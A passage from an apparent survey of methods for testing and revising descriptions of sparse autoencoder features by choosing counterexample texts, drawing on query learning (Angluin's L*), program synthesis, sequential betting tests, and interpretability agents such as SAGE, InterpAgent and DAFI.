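"He can't swim" is a poor test because all six descriptions predict that the feature will activate on it, so an activation would rule none of them out. An explainer that only tries texts like its examples will mostly run tests of this kind, as the less successful models did in Bertolazzi and colleagues' word game.

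"Rosa won't leave" splits the descriptions three to three, so either result rules out half of them. If the feature stays at zero, descriptions 1, 5 and 6 remain. If it also stays at zero on "She cannot go", that rules out description 6. If it then activates on "Anna's dog can't bark", that rules out description 5, leaving only description 1.

No plan can guarantee an answer in fewer than three tests, because two yes-or-no answers have only four possible combinations and there are six descriptions. With luck, one test is enough. "I won't eat candy" fits every description except the first, so only the first remains if the feature stays at zero, and the other five remain if it activates.

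### The halving rule

Suppose N descriptions remain and n of them cover a text. If the text activates the feature, those n descriptions are kept; otherwise, the other N − n are. In the worse case, the number kept is the larger of the two, which is smallest when n is half of N. The rule is therefore to test a text that about half of the remaining descriptions cover.

After *k* tests there are at most 2ᵏ combinations of answers, so identifying one description out of N takes at least log₂ N tests in the worst case. If an even split is available every time, log₂ N rounded up is also enough. The table sets this beside the earlier numbers of random texts, which allowed an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence:

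| Description language | Descriptions | Random texts | Tests with even splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six "can't" descriptions | 6 | 479 | 3 |
| A list of concepts | 1,000 | 991 | 10 |
| Logic rules with 20 symbols and up to four conditions | 390 million | about 2,280 | 29 |
| Any ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁴⁰ | about 9,510 | 133 |

The last column is a best case, because even splits may not exist. Suppose each of 1,000 descriptions names a different word. A text that splits them evenly would have to contain 500 of those words, and no sensible text does. An activating example helps much more. If it has 32 different words and one of them is responsible, deleting half of the remaining candidates in each test finds that word in five tests.

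Most of the work of finding a good test text doesn't involve the model being studied. A language model can propose a hundred texts, and software can apply every candidate description to each one and pick the text on which their predictions split most evenly. Applying the descriptions is much slower if they are written in English. The recorded activations may already include a suitable text, in which case the model being studied doesn't have to be run again.

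### Unequal and unreliable candidates

Some descriptions are more plausible than others from the start. Let p(d) be the probability that description *d* is right, and let *q* be the total probability of the descriptions that cover a text. The uncertainty about which description is right, in bits, is the entropy

H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d).

The information gain of a test is the average amount by which its answer reduces H. If the right description always predicts the answer correctly, H has two parts: the uncertainty about the answer, and the average uncertainty that remains once the answer is known. The gain is therefore the first part,

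h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

It reaches its maximum of one bit when *q* is one half, which is the halving rule with probabilities instead of a count.

The weights can change which test is best. If all six descriptions are equally likely, "Rosa won't leave" yields one bit and "I won't eat candy" yields 0.65. If description 1 has a probability of 50% and the others 10% each, "Rosa won't leave" yields 0.88 bits and "I won't eat candy" yields one bit. This approach needs a source for the weights, but Chan and Cotterell found that the weights language models assigned were unreliable.

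Real features also miss some texts that seem to fit their pattern. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to its activating examples, and point out that the examples themselves don't reveal it. Suppose that, even under the right description, the feature gives an unexpected answer with probability *e*. The chance of activation is then r = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e, and the information gain falls to

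h(r) − h(e).

With *e* at 10%, a test that splits the descriptions evenly gains 0.53 bits instead of one, so a tester needs about twice as many tests. No single answer eliminates a description. If the feature stays at zero on "Rosa won't leave", descriptions 1, 5 and 6 rise from 16.7% to 30% each, and the others fall to 3.3% each.

Running the same text again doesn't help, because it gives the same value. The tester has to vary the parts that shouldn't matter, for example with "The shop won't open" and "My car won't start".

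### How L* learns an automaton

The halving rule needs a list of candidates. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduces L*, an algorithm that uses membership and equivalence queries to identify any deterministic finite automaton without such a list.

It relies on a simple fact about states. Two beginnings of a text can share a state if every possible ending gives the same answer after both. If some ending activates the feature after one beginning but not after the other, they need different states. L* keeps a table of beginnings and endings and fills it in with membership queries. The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* present a version with four steps:

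1. Start with the empty beginning and the empty ending.
2. Extend each beginning by each possible token. If an extended text gives a combination of answers that no beginning in the table has, add it as a new beginning. Repeat until there are no new combinations.
3. Build an automaton with one state for each beginning, and make an equivalence query.
4. If there is a counterexample, use a binary search to find a place where the automaton moves to a wrong state. Add the beginning and the ending that expose the mistake, and return to step 2.

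Suppose that a feature activates on any text in which "'t" directly follows "can", and that the only tokens are "can", "'t" and "the". None of these activates the feature alone, so the first automaton has one state and rejects everything. The counterexample is "can't". The automaton treats the text after "can" as if nothing had come before it, but "'t" activates the feature only after "can". L* therefore adds "can" as a beginning and "'t" as an ending. Extending "can" by "'t" then gives a third combination of answers:

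| Beginning | No ending | Ending "'t" |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | no | no |
| "can" | no | yes |
| "can't" | yes | yes |

Every further extension matches one of these rows. For instance, "Can the" behaves like the empty beginning. The resulting automaton has three states and is correct, so L* needed two equivalence queries.

For an automaton with *m* states, *s* tokens and counterexamples of at most *n* tokens, L* makes at most *m* equivalence queries and about m²(1 + s) + m log₂ n membership queries. These numbers are small for textbook alphabets, but with ten states and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit is about five million membership queries for one feature. Treating tokens that behave alike as a single symbol would greatly reduce this limit, but that requires knowing which tokens behave alike.

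The result is consistent with the proofs that learning automata is hard, because in those proofs the learner has to use examples somebody else supplied, while L* picks the strings that show which state it is missing.

### What each kind of query contributes

Membership queries alone can't identify an automaton of unknown size, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of answers. A learner using only equivalence queries can eventually find the right automaton by proposing every automaton in turn, but this can take exponentially long.

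A learner needs far fewer equivalence queries if it may propose descriptions from outside the language. Angluin describes a majority vote in which the learner proposes a description that covers exactly the texts that more than half of the remaining descriptions cover. Any counterexample then contradicts at least half of the remaining descriptions, so log₂ N queries are enough. For the six "can't" descriptions, the majority covers "I won't go", because descriptions 2 to 5 do. If the feature responds only to "can't", that text could come back as a counterexample, which would remove all four. Unlike the halving rule, this method doesn't require a text that splits the candidates evenly, but somebody has to answer the equivalence queries.

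Some kinds of rules can be identified quickly only with the help of membership queries. One example is rules that list at most *k* combinations of conditions, any one of which satisfies the rule. Angluin reports that if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can identify these rules from equivalence queries alone when every proposal must have the same form. A polynomial-time algorithm does exist when membership queries are also allowed.

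Angluin's method for a related kind of rule resembles what Neuron to Graph does when it trims a text. Suppose that a feature activates if a text contains every word in at least one of several sets, and that extra words never turn it off:

1. Start with the description "never activates".
2. Get an activating text that the description misses.
3. Delete one word at a time and run the text again. Leave the word out if the feature still activates, and put it back if not.
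4. Add the remaining set of words to the description, and return to step 2.

Learning a feature with *m* sets takes at most *m* + 1 equivalence queries, plus at most one membership query per word in the text for each set. The method fails for rules like the one Friedman and colleagues found, in which "Montreal" suppresses a response to a Canadian city followed by "speaks". Deleting "Montreal" could turn the feature on, and the method does not search for texts where adding a word turns it off.

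Angluin proves that, for the same kind of rule, a learner can need exponentially many queries if the answer to an equivalence query is only yes or no, with no counterexample.

### Replacing the equivalence query

Angluin suggests random texts as a practical substitute for equivalence queries. If the proposed description is right on all of them, the learner treats the answer as yes, and otherwise the failure serves as the counterexample. Each revised description gets another chance to pass by luck, so later checks need more texts. To keep the total risk of accepting a description with an error rate above ε below δ, the *i*-th check can use

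(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2) / ε

texts. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 369 for the first check and about 69 more for each later one. The guarantee covers only the source of the texts, and for a rare feature, "never activates" can still pass.

A directed search is better at finding rare mistakes. *CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could reconstruct 1,114 hidden Python functions. A model started with ten examples and could request more, up to 30 in total. It could also submit a program, up to twice, to software that searched for inputs on which the program's output differed from the hidden function's. The best of the 18 models, o3-mini, passed this check on 52.7% of the functions when their names were hidden. These models are now old, but the setup is still a good match for features. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent,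 so even a program that passed could be wrong on an input the software didn't try.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Software engineers have used the same loop to complete unfinished programs. In Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, a programmer writes a program with holes and a slow but correct version of the same function. The method alternates between two solvers:

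1. Pick a random input.
2. One solver fills the holes so that the program is correct on every input collected so far.
3. The other solver looks for an input on which the completed program is wrong. If there is none, the program is finished.
4. Otherwise, add that input to the collection and return to step 2.

In a toy example from Solar-Lezama's later work, a solver must replace □ with a number so that x · □ equals x + x. If the first input is 0, any number fits, so the solver might choose 5. A second solver might then return 1 as a counterexample, and only 2 fits both inputs. The input 0, like "He can't swim", did not help narrow the choice.

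The method relies on the empirical hypothesis that a few inputs usually determine the answer, though in the worst case it has to collect every possible input (Solar-Lezama, 2012, *Program sketching*). For one sketch of the AES cipher, it found more than 1,024 32-bit constants after only 600 candidates.

Tests of a feature can't be this efficient if each one gives only a yes or no. There are at least 2³²⁷⁶⁸ ways to set those constants, and 600 yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2⁶⁰⁰ possibilities. A cipher's output has many bits, so one input can rule out far more than half of the candidates. Recording the feature's activation on every token gives some of the same benefit. On "I won't eat candy", the position of the activation shows whether the feature responded to "won't" or to "candy".

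Features also have no equivalent of the second solver, which can prove that no counterexample exists. The loop can still run without such a solver. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) defines a weaker query that returns a counterexample if the search finds one, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Texts that distinguish two descriptions

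*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) presents a method for cases such as disguised malware, where we can run a program but have no specification to check against. The same is true of a feature. *Satisfiability and Synthesis Modulo Oracles* (2021) explains that the system finds a program that fits the examples, then looks for a different program that also fits them and an input on which the two disagree. It runs the original program on that input and adds the result to the examples. When it can find no such alternative, one check of the final program may be enough.

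The search for a distinguishing input compares only the two candidates, so it doesn't use the model. For descriptions 1 and 6, "the word can't" and "a word beginning with can", it might return "She cannot go". Running that text through the model then eliminates at least one of the two, but it may eliminate only one, so N descriptions could take N − 1 tests. If several texts distinguish the pair, the halving rule can choose among them. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) also keeps several hypotheses about an SAE feature and designs contrasting texts to separate them.

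### What a teacher could do

A teacher who already knows the right description can pick examples more efficiently than any learner. The teaching dimension, a measure that Goldman and Kearns introduced, is the number of labeled examples such a teacher needs to single out a description, for whichever description in the language needs the most. The teacher can do this for five of the six "can't" descriptions with one text:

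| Right description | Text and answer that leave only this description |
|---|---|
| 1. the word "can't" | "I won't eat candy", no |
| 2. contraction in "n't" | "Rosa won't leave", yes, and "Ann's dog will not bark", no |
| 3. negated auxiliary | "Rosa will not leave", yes |
| 4. apostrophe | "Ann's book fell", yes |
| 5. pronoun, then contracted verb | "Anna's dog can't bark", no |
| 6. word beginning with "can" | "The candles burn", yes |

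Identifying description 2 takes two texts, because any text it covers also fits descriptions 3 and 4, and any text it doesn't cover can't rule out description 1. The teaching dimension is therefore two, but a learner needs three tests in the worst case because it doesn't know which row applies.

The teaching dimension is a lower limit on the number of membership queries a tester needs, because any texts and answers that rule out every description but one would also be enough for a teacher. Jha and Seshia prove a similar limit on the number of counterexamples in counterexample-guided synthesis. For some description languages, the limit is very large.

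### Why testing can't rule out a rare trigger

Suppose the description "the word can't" fits a feature on every text tested so far. The feature might also activate on one untested text *s* that doesn't contain "can't", such as a particular string of 32 random tokens. The description "the word can't, or exactly the text *s*" differs from "the word can't" only on *s*, so only testing *s* can rule it out. Ruling out every such description would require testing every text without "can't", and there are about 10¹⁵⁰ texts of 32 tokens.

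Choosing examples cleverly doesn't help here, because each text separates only one candidate from all the others. If texts could split the candidates evenly, about 500 tests would be enough for 10¹⁵⁰ of them. Negative results also give no hint of where to look next. Angluin makes this precise for the class of sets that each contain a single binary string of length *n*. An opponent who answers no to membership queries for as long as possible forces the learner to make 2ⁿ − 1 of them. If the set might also be empty, the learner has to try all 2ⁿ strings. Even a teacher who knew that the feature had no extra trigger would need just as many examples to demonstrate it.

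An equivalence query for "the word can't" would reveal the trigger at once, but a search used in its place could miss it. Testing cannot rule out a rare extra trigger unless it covers every text or the tester assumes something about the feature.

One possible assumption is that triggers aren't too rare. If the unknown triggers make up at least a share ε of the texts from some source, a large enough random sample from that source will probably include one. Another possible assumption is that the description language contains no arbitrary exceptions, as in the list of six descriptions. Researchers can also use the model's weights, which the argument leaves out, to search for texts that are likely to activate the feature. But a failed search doesn't rule out other triggers unless the researchers can derive an upper bound on the feature's value for all untested texts.

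### What can go wrong with the tests

Testing can find the right description only if it is among the candidates. Suppose the feature responds to both "can't" and "cannot", which none of the six descriptions states. The feature stays at zero on "Rosa won't leave" and activates on "She cannot go", which leaves only description 6, a word beginning with "can", even though it is wrong. Testing "The candles burn" would reveal the error, because the feature would stay at zero. A tester should therefore keep trying to refute the last remaining description and, if that description fails, ask the explainer for new candidates.

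A test text always contains more than the property being tested. If the feature stays at zero on "Rosa won't leave", the reason could be "Rosa" or "leave" rather than "won't". Also running "Rosa can't leave" would show whether the change from "can't" to "won't" matters. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends that controls preserve whatever the description implies shouldn't matter. A feature that supposedly responds to a grammatical category should keep responding when the words change, but a feature for one particular word doesn't have to.

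The most informative text may be an odd one. A text with 500 unrelated words could split a list of concepts evenly, but the model may process it quite differently from ordinary prose. Angluin saw a similar difficulty in medicine, where a learning system might have to produce a complete simulated X-ray to query one property of a tumor. Odd texts can also separate concepts whose differences nobody cares about.

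Finally, the result of a test depends on the activation threshold. If a feature responds strongly to "can't" and weakly to other contractions ending in "n't", a tester who sees the activations first can choose a threshold that supports either description 1 or description 2. Fixing the threshold in advance is safer, as is using descriptions that predict activation strength.

### When to stop

If the answers are reliable and the list of candidate descriptions is complete, testing can stop when only one description is left. Usually neither condition holds, and the tester has to judge whether a description is accurate enough. A tester who checks the results repeatedly and stops when they look good will reach false conclusions too often. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps recalculating an ordinary p-value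 as results come in is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

Their remedy treats testing as a series of bets. Suppose the claim is that at least 90% of the texts a description covers activate the feature. A skeptic who suspects the true figure is 70% starts with a stake of 1 and draws covered texts at random. After each text, the skeptic multiplies the stake by the probability of the result if the figure is 70%, divided by its probability if the figure is 90%. This multiplier is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, if the text activates the feature, and 0.3/0.1 = 3 if it doesn't.

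If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, no matter when the skeptic stops, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The skeptic can therefore reject the claim once the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of error. Three failures in a row are enough (3³ = 27), and so are five failures and nine successes.

To support a description, the tester can bet the other way, that the true figure is 99%, against the claim that it is at most 90%. Each success multiplies the stake by 1.1, and each failure divides it by 10. The stake reaches 20 after 32 successes in a row, or after 56 successes and one failure.

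Zhou and colleagues also let the tester use the results so far to decide which group of inputs to sample next. For a feature, one group could be texts with "won't" and another texts with "cannot". The tester checks whether every group above a minimum size meets the required score. Evidence that one doesn't can accumulate within 20 observations. A pass shows that this tester's strategy didn't find a weak group, but it supports the general claim only if the strategy would eventually have found such a group if it existed. Because of the minimum size, the test also doesn't cover a trigger that consists of a single text.

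A tester who concentrates on likely failures gets a distorted estimate of overall accuracy, but weighting can correct it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, weights each test result by the test's probability under ordinary sampling divided by its probability under the sampling actually used. For example, if 1% of ordinary texts mention candy, and the tester draws half of the tests from ordinary texts and half from texts that mention candy, then each result on a candy text gets a weight of about 0.02 and every other result gets a weight of 2.

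The margin of error has to be wider if the tester can stop at any time. With 1,000 unweighted tests and 95% confidence, the standard margin that Asiaee starts from is 0.043, which assumes the tester fixed the number of tests in advance. The simplest margin that remains valid at every stopping point is 0.095, and the weights in the candy example double it to 0.19. A method based on betting reduced the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30 in Asiaee's experiments on causal explanations of networks. The same mathematics applies to any average of scores between 0 and 1, including the accuracy of a description.

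Testing many features adds another source of error. If researchers test 1,000 correct descriptions, each with a 5% risk of being wrongly rejected, they may reject about 50. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Khera, combines the betting approach with a procedure that limits the share of false discoveries across a set of features. Khera switched off features in GPT-2 small during a task that requires identifying the right person in a sentence. Of 89 candidate features, six passed the test for being necessary to the task, and five of those had published descriptions that fit the task. The test measures whether a feature matters to the model's output, so a feature could pass even if its description were wrong.

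## Systems that test and revise feature descriptions

Several systems now look for counterexamples to descriptions of real features and revise the descriptions that fail. The idea dates back to the start of the standard pipeline in 2023, when OpenAI researchers asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its explanations of neurons, measured the neurons' activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the explanations to fit the results. The revisions raised the explanations' scores. Later systems differ mainly in where they get their test texts and in what they do when a description fails a test.

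### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real feature, so it is hard to tell whether a revision is an improvement. In *FIND* (2023), Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues avoided this problem by building more than 2,000 functions themselves. An agent can call each function on any input but can't inspect how it works.

The functions most similar to features measure how strongly a word relates to a hidden concept. Of these, 140 have a single concept, such as plants and botany, and 60 have two unrelated concepts, such as time and winter sports, to imitate polysemantic neurons. The language model Vicuna-13B computes the values, so they are slightly noisy. Words that people had listed for a concept averaged 0.85, and words listed for other concepts averaged 0.08. Some of the other functions have exceptions, such as one that returns a country's capital unless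 the country is in South America.

For functions on numbers and strings, the agent also writes code, and software compares the code's outputs with the true function's. The score for a written description depends on whether a language model can use it to pick the function's input-output pair from a set of three. The other two pairs come from other functions, so a random guess is right a third of the time.

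Agents that chose their own inputs did better than methods that only described a fixed set of examples, but the best agent still failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The descriptions tended to capture a function's overall behavior and miss local details. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the 48% figure is out of date. The type of error is still relevant, because an agent that has found the general rule has to search for exceptions and can't infer their location from its earlier results.

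### Close negatives from existing text

The easiest counterexamples to obtain are texts that already exist. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, test descriptions on sentences that are similar to a feature's activating examples but don't activate it. They report that these sentences expose biases in existing methods, which tend to produce descriptions that are too broad.

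In the invented "can't" example, the description "any contraction in n't" usually survived a test on 20 random negatives, because only 1% of such texts contained another such contraction. If a search for similar texts raised that share to 30%, the description would survive fewer than one test in a thousand.

The result depends on how the search measures similarity. A search based on meaning might return "I am unable to go", which tests whether the feature responds to the idea of inability, but not whether it responds to other contractions. A corpus may also lack the text that would expose a mistake in the feature description.

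Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also changed the explainer to write descriptions made of separate components and to revise them in a tree-based search. Both changes improved the descriptions.

### Texts written to test a hypothesis

SAGE, the system that corrected the label of feature 24625, has a language model write the tests. Han and colleagues use GPT-5 for every role in the process:

1. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and proposes four hypotheses. The prompt asks for at least one about what does not activate the feature.
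2. For each hypothesis, GPT-5 writes a text that should activate the feature if the hypothesis is right. Software runs the text through the model and records the activations.
3. GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis if the activation is strong, as predicted, and rejects it after repeated failures. If the result fits only partly, GPT-5 refines the hypothesis. If the result contradicts the prediction outright, GPT-5 keeps the hypothesis for the time being and writes another text to find out why.
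4. GPT-5 reviews the evidence, asks for a few more tests if there are gaps, and combines the accepted hypotheses into one description.

Some of these tests are good counterexamples. Neuronpedia labeled one feature in Gemma-2-2b "multithreading synchronization", with an emphasis on locks, which in programming stop two processes from changing the same data at once. SAGE found that the feature activates on locks in Python, C++ and Java but not on "He turned the lock on the door", so it doesn't respond to the word "lock" in general.

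Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, also using GPT-5, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. Besides the generation score, they report a prediction score, the correlation between predicted and true activations on other texts. Averaged over the four layers, the results are:

| Model | Generation, Neuronpedia | Generation, SAGE | Prediction, Neuronpedia | Prediction, SAGE |
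|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The largest relative gain was in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, where the generation score rose from 0.12 to 0.67, but that result comes from only ten features.

Generation scores improved much more than prediction scores, probably because SAGE mostly tests whether texts written from a hypothesis activate the feature, which is also what the generation score measures. Such tests rarely reveal that a description is too narrow, and some of SAGE's descriptions may be too narrow. For a feature in layer 3 of Qwen3-4b, part of the description covers "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but excludes "Amsterdam", "hamster" and plurals. This is close to a list of the words tested, so it provides little help in predicting whether the feature activates on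 other words.

In a separate experiment, starting with more hypotheses raised the prediction score only slightly, from 0.648 with five to 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen. Han and colleagues found that the additional hypotheses were often redundant.

### Comparing revisions with the first description

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* presents InterpAgent, which starts from an ordinary one-shot description and revises it up to four times. For each version, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It scores the version on seven measures. Two compare the feature's activations on the two groups of texts, and one compares the wording of the description with that of the examples. For the other four, a language model applies or rates the description. The agent ranks the versions by their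 average rank across the seven measures and uses the weakest measures to decide what to change next.

One of the four revised descriptions ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If the four revisions and the original one-shot description were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. The researchers nonetheless conclude that revision consistently beats the one-shot description.

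The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that level, and the result for GPT-4o mini is well below it. The chance level is probably lower than 80%, because the revised versions resemble one another. If all four revisions were identical, it would be 50%. Revision may therefore have helped, but these win rates are weak evidence that it did. A better test would compare the original with only the final version, on texts that the agent had not used for either.

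Revision clearly improved the description of one feature in Gemma-2-2b. The one-shot description was "expressions related to knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting". It scored 0.89 on detection, but texts written from it activated the feature no more than the controls did. The agent noticed that the examples were in French, and its best revision describes informal French in discussions of technology. Activation on texts written from this revision differed from activation on the controls by 2.53 standard deviations.

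The same case shows how unreliable a test with 12 texts on each side can be. Another revision had almost the same wording, but its texts activated the feature 0.72 standard deviations less than its controls did. All four revisions kept the first description's reference to technology, and comparing 12 French posts about technology with 12 English controls wouldn't show whether the topic matters.

At least one of the seven measures can favor vague descriptions. InterpAgent's version of fuzzing marks one or two random tokens in an activating text and gives credit if the language model answers that they explain the activation. A precise description should usually lead to the answer no, which earns no credit.

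The agent's extra work is affordable. With GPT-4o mini, the agent made 13 calls and used about 17,000 tokens per feature, at a cost of $0.0061, compared with $0.0002 for a one-shot description. Running the agent on a million features would cost about $6,100.

*Multi-shot AutoInterp* (Maher, Schrader and Ayonrinde, 2026) focuses on features that are hard to interpret. Its agents also form hypotheses, test them on new texts and revise them, and the resulting descriptions predicted activations 7.7% more accurately than those from current methods. One feature that had seemed opaque turned out to respond to tokens that express conceptual parallelism. Maher and colleagues suggest that some features seem uninterpretable only because researchers allow a single attempt at explaining them. The right comparison for this claim is a second one-shot attempt, because if features are selected for a low-scoring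 first description, almost any new attempt will tend to score better.

### Testing both sides of the boundary

*DAFI*, an agent from September 2026, tests texts just outside a description as well as texts inside it. *From Input to Output* explains that a language model reads the description and writes a set P of texts that should activate the feature and a set B of near misses that should not. The measures are:

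- activation coverage (Act), the share of texts in P that activate the feature;
- boundary rejection (Bnd), the share of texts in B that do not;
- the Input score, 2·Act·Bnd / (Act + Bnd), which is high only if both shares are high.

Unlike the generation score, the Input score can expose a description that is too narrow. If the description mentions only "can't" but the feature responds to every contraction in "n't", Act is 1. If the near misses are "I won't go" and "I cannot go", the first also activates the feature, so Bnd is 0.5 and the Input score is 0.67. The score would not have exposed the error if both near misses had contained "cannot".

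DAFI has up to ten rounds to raise both shares to at least 0.8. If Act is low, it narrows the description to the pattern it has observed and writes new activating texts. If Bnd is low, it adds explicit exclusions and writes harder near misses. For instance, one feature's description began as a mixture of "added" and words about supplements. After five rounds, it covered words for adding in several languages and excluded "extra" and "supplementary".

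The researchers compared DAFI with SAGE on 100 features of Gemma-2-2B. They also ran Claude Code, a general programming agent, on 25 features with no limit on its token use:

| Method | Activation coverage | Boundary rejection | Input score | Tokens per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 84.6% | 72.8% | 78.3% | 0.80 million |
| DAFI, first description | 83.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | not reported |
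| DAFI, after revision | 91.6% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 0.76 million |
| Claude Code, 25 features | 97.6% | 90.7% | 94.0% | 13.3 million |

DAFI's token count also includes the tokens it uses to study how each feature affects the model's output. DAFI led SAGE by 3.8 points before revising its descriptions and by 13.1 points afterward. The 9.3-point gain came from revising the descriptions against the same score that the researchers report, which SAGE had no opportunity to do.

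Repeated testing can also raise the score by luck. The reported averages fit a test with five texts of each kind. Suppose a description correctly classifies 70% of the texts on each side of the boundary. It has a 28% chance of getting at least four out of five right on both sides. If the agent writes new texts for each of three rounds and the description gets no better, the chance of reaching that score at least once is about 63%. DAFI used 2.9 rounds per feature on average. The agent also computes a new activation threshold for each hypothesis, which adds another source of variation. Testing the final description once more, on new texts and with a fixed threshold, would remove both problems.

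DAFI stores its successful revisions and turns recurring ones into general advice for later features. With advice from Gemma-2-2B, its Input score on 100 features of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 75.3% to 80.5%, and it used 14.5% fewer tokens. Some of the advice may lead to better descriptions and some to tests that are easier to pass, and either would raise the Input score.

### Trying every token

DAFI can also find activating examples without a corpus. It places each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in Gemma's vocabulary after the beginning-of-text marker, runs each text through the model, and records which ones activate the feature. This makes every possible membership query for one-token texts. Doing the same for two-token texts would take about 66 billion runs.

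A feature that depends on context may not respond to any single token. When *From Input to Output* tested one such feature, none of the 255,994 tokens activated it on its own. The agent then put "Despite" before each token, and 39 of them activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless". To find these, the agent first had to guess a useful context. A scan of single tokens would also miss the invented "can't" feature, because "'t" activates it only after "can".

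Descriptions that started from these scans reached an Input score of 88.5%, compared with 91.4% for those that started from Neuronpedia's examples. For a single feature, the scans processed 87% fewer tokens than a pass through Neuronpedia's corpus, but for all 100 features they processed 86% more, because one pass covers every feature while each follow-up scan in the experiment covered only one.

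A scan can find activating tokens that are missing from the corpus examples. Neuronpedia's 45 examples for one feature in layer 18 consist mostly of the English word "the". The scan found 22 other activating tokens, including "InThe" (activation 40.25) and the Italian "Nella" (17.75). The agent then tried the description "Italian prepositional articles", such as "nel" and "nella". This description scored 100% on both activation coverage and boundary rejection, even though it leaves out "the" and "InThe". The near misses evidently didn't include texts that would have revealed the omission, so even a perfect Input score does not show that a description covers most of what activates a feature.

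### Training the explainer on failed descriptions

The systems above test descriptions one feature at a time and, apart from DAFI's stored advice, start again with the next feature. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, use failed tests to train the explainer itself. It doesn't read any example texts. Instead, it receives the feature's direction, the list of numbers that the feature adds to the model's internal state, inserted into its own internal state. The training has three stages:

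1. Teach a language model to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions from the features' directions.
2. For new features, have it write several descriptions. Another model writes texts from each one, and the description's score is the highest activation that any of these texts produces.
3. Pair the best description with one that scored clearly lower, and train the explainer to prefer the better one. Repeat the second and third stages once with the improved explainer.

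Where possible, the lower-scoring description in each pair is the best of those that score below the other by at least a set margin. The explainer therefore has to learn to distinguish descriptions that only sound plausible from those that lead to texts that activate the feature.

On unseen features in two layers of each of three models, the generation score was 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points higher than that of the best Neuronpedia descriptions, which came from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results were less consistent on a measure of how well descriptions capture activating inputs, ranging from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 9.3.

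The training score counts only the best of several texts, so a description can score well even if most of its texts fail to activate the feature. The score also doesn't penalize a description for leaving things out. For one feature, the trained explainer wrote a long description about the programming language Dart that named specific files and concepts. A sentence containing many of these terms produced an activation of 135.54, compared with a previous recorded maximum of 80.589. The description is very effective for writing text that activates the feature, but it may be a poor guide to which ordinary texts do so.

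### Attempts to refute reasoning features

Counterexamples matter most when a description makes a large claim. Some researchers have identified "reasoning features" by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down", so a feature that only detects these phrases would pass this test. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) set out to distinguish such features from those that detect reasoning.

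They require a reasoning feature to activate on reasoning, including when it is paraphrased, and not to respond to the phrases that often accompany it. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from web text. They then inserted a few of each feature's most strongly activating tokens into ordinary text. The variants included three single tokens, two pairs, one group of three, and tokens with their usual context.

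Between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded to at least one kind of insertion, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Each feature's classification depends on its strongest response to any variant. In the 14 main combinations, an average of 44% of candidates showed an effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations. A few tokens are enough to cause a large increase in these features without any reasoning, but tokens might explain only part of the response in features with small effects.

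Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the remaining features more closely with Gemini 3 Pro. The model proposed what each feature detects, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that fit the proposed pattern but contained no reasoning. It counted if it activated the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum on the reasoning examples. The second was a rewording of a text that had activated the feature. It counted if it kept the reasoning but reduced the activation to less than 5% of that maximum. The search ended after ten rounds, or sooner if Gemini had produced three counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then classified each feature using all the evidence, and found no reasoning features among the 248.

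Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. Suppose that the internal state on a reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue such as "wait". The vector g represents everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. It spreads randomly over *k* − 1 other directions and has an average squared length of 1. If the dictionary contains exactly these directions, at right angles to one another, a sparsity penalty λ reduces every entry by λ/2 and sets smaller entries to zero. The cue has one large entry, while g has many small ones. Ma and colleagues prove that the average squared length of what remains of b·g is at most

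b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

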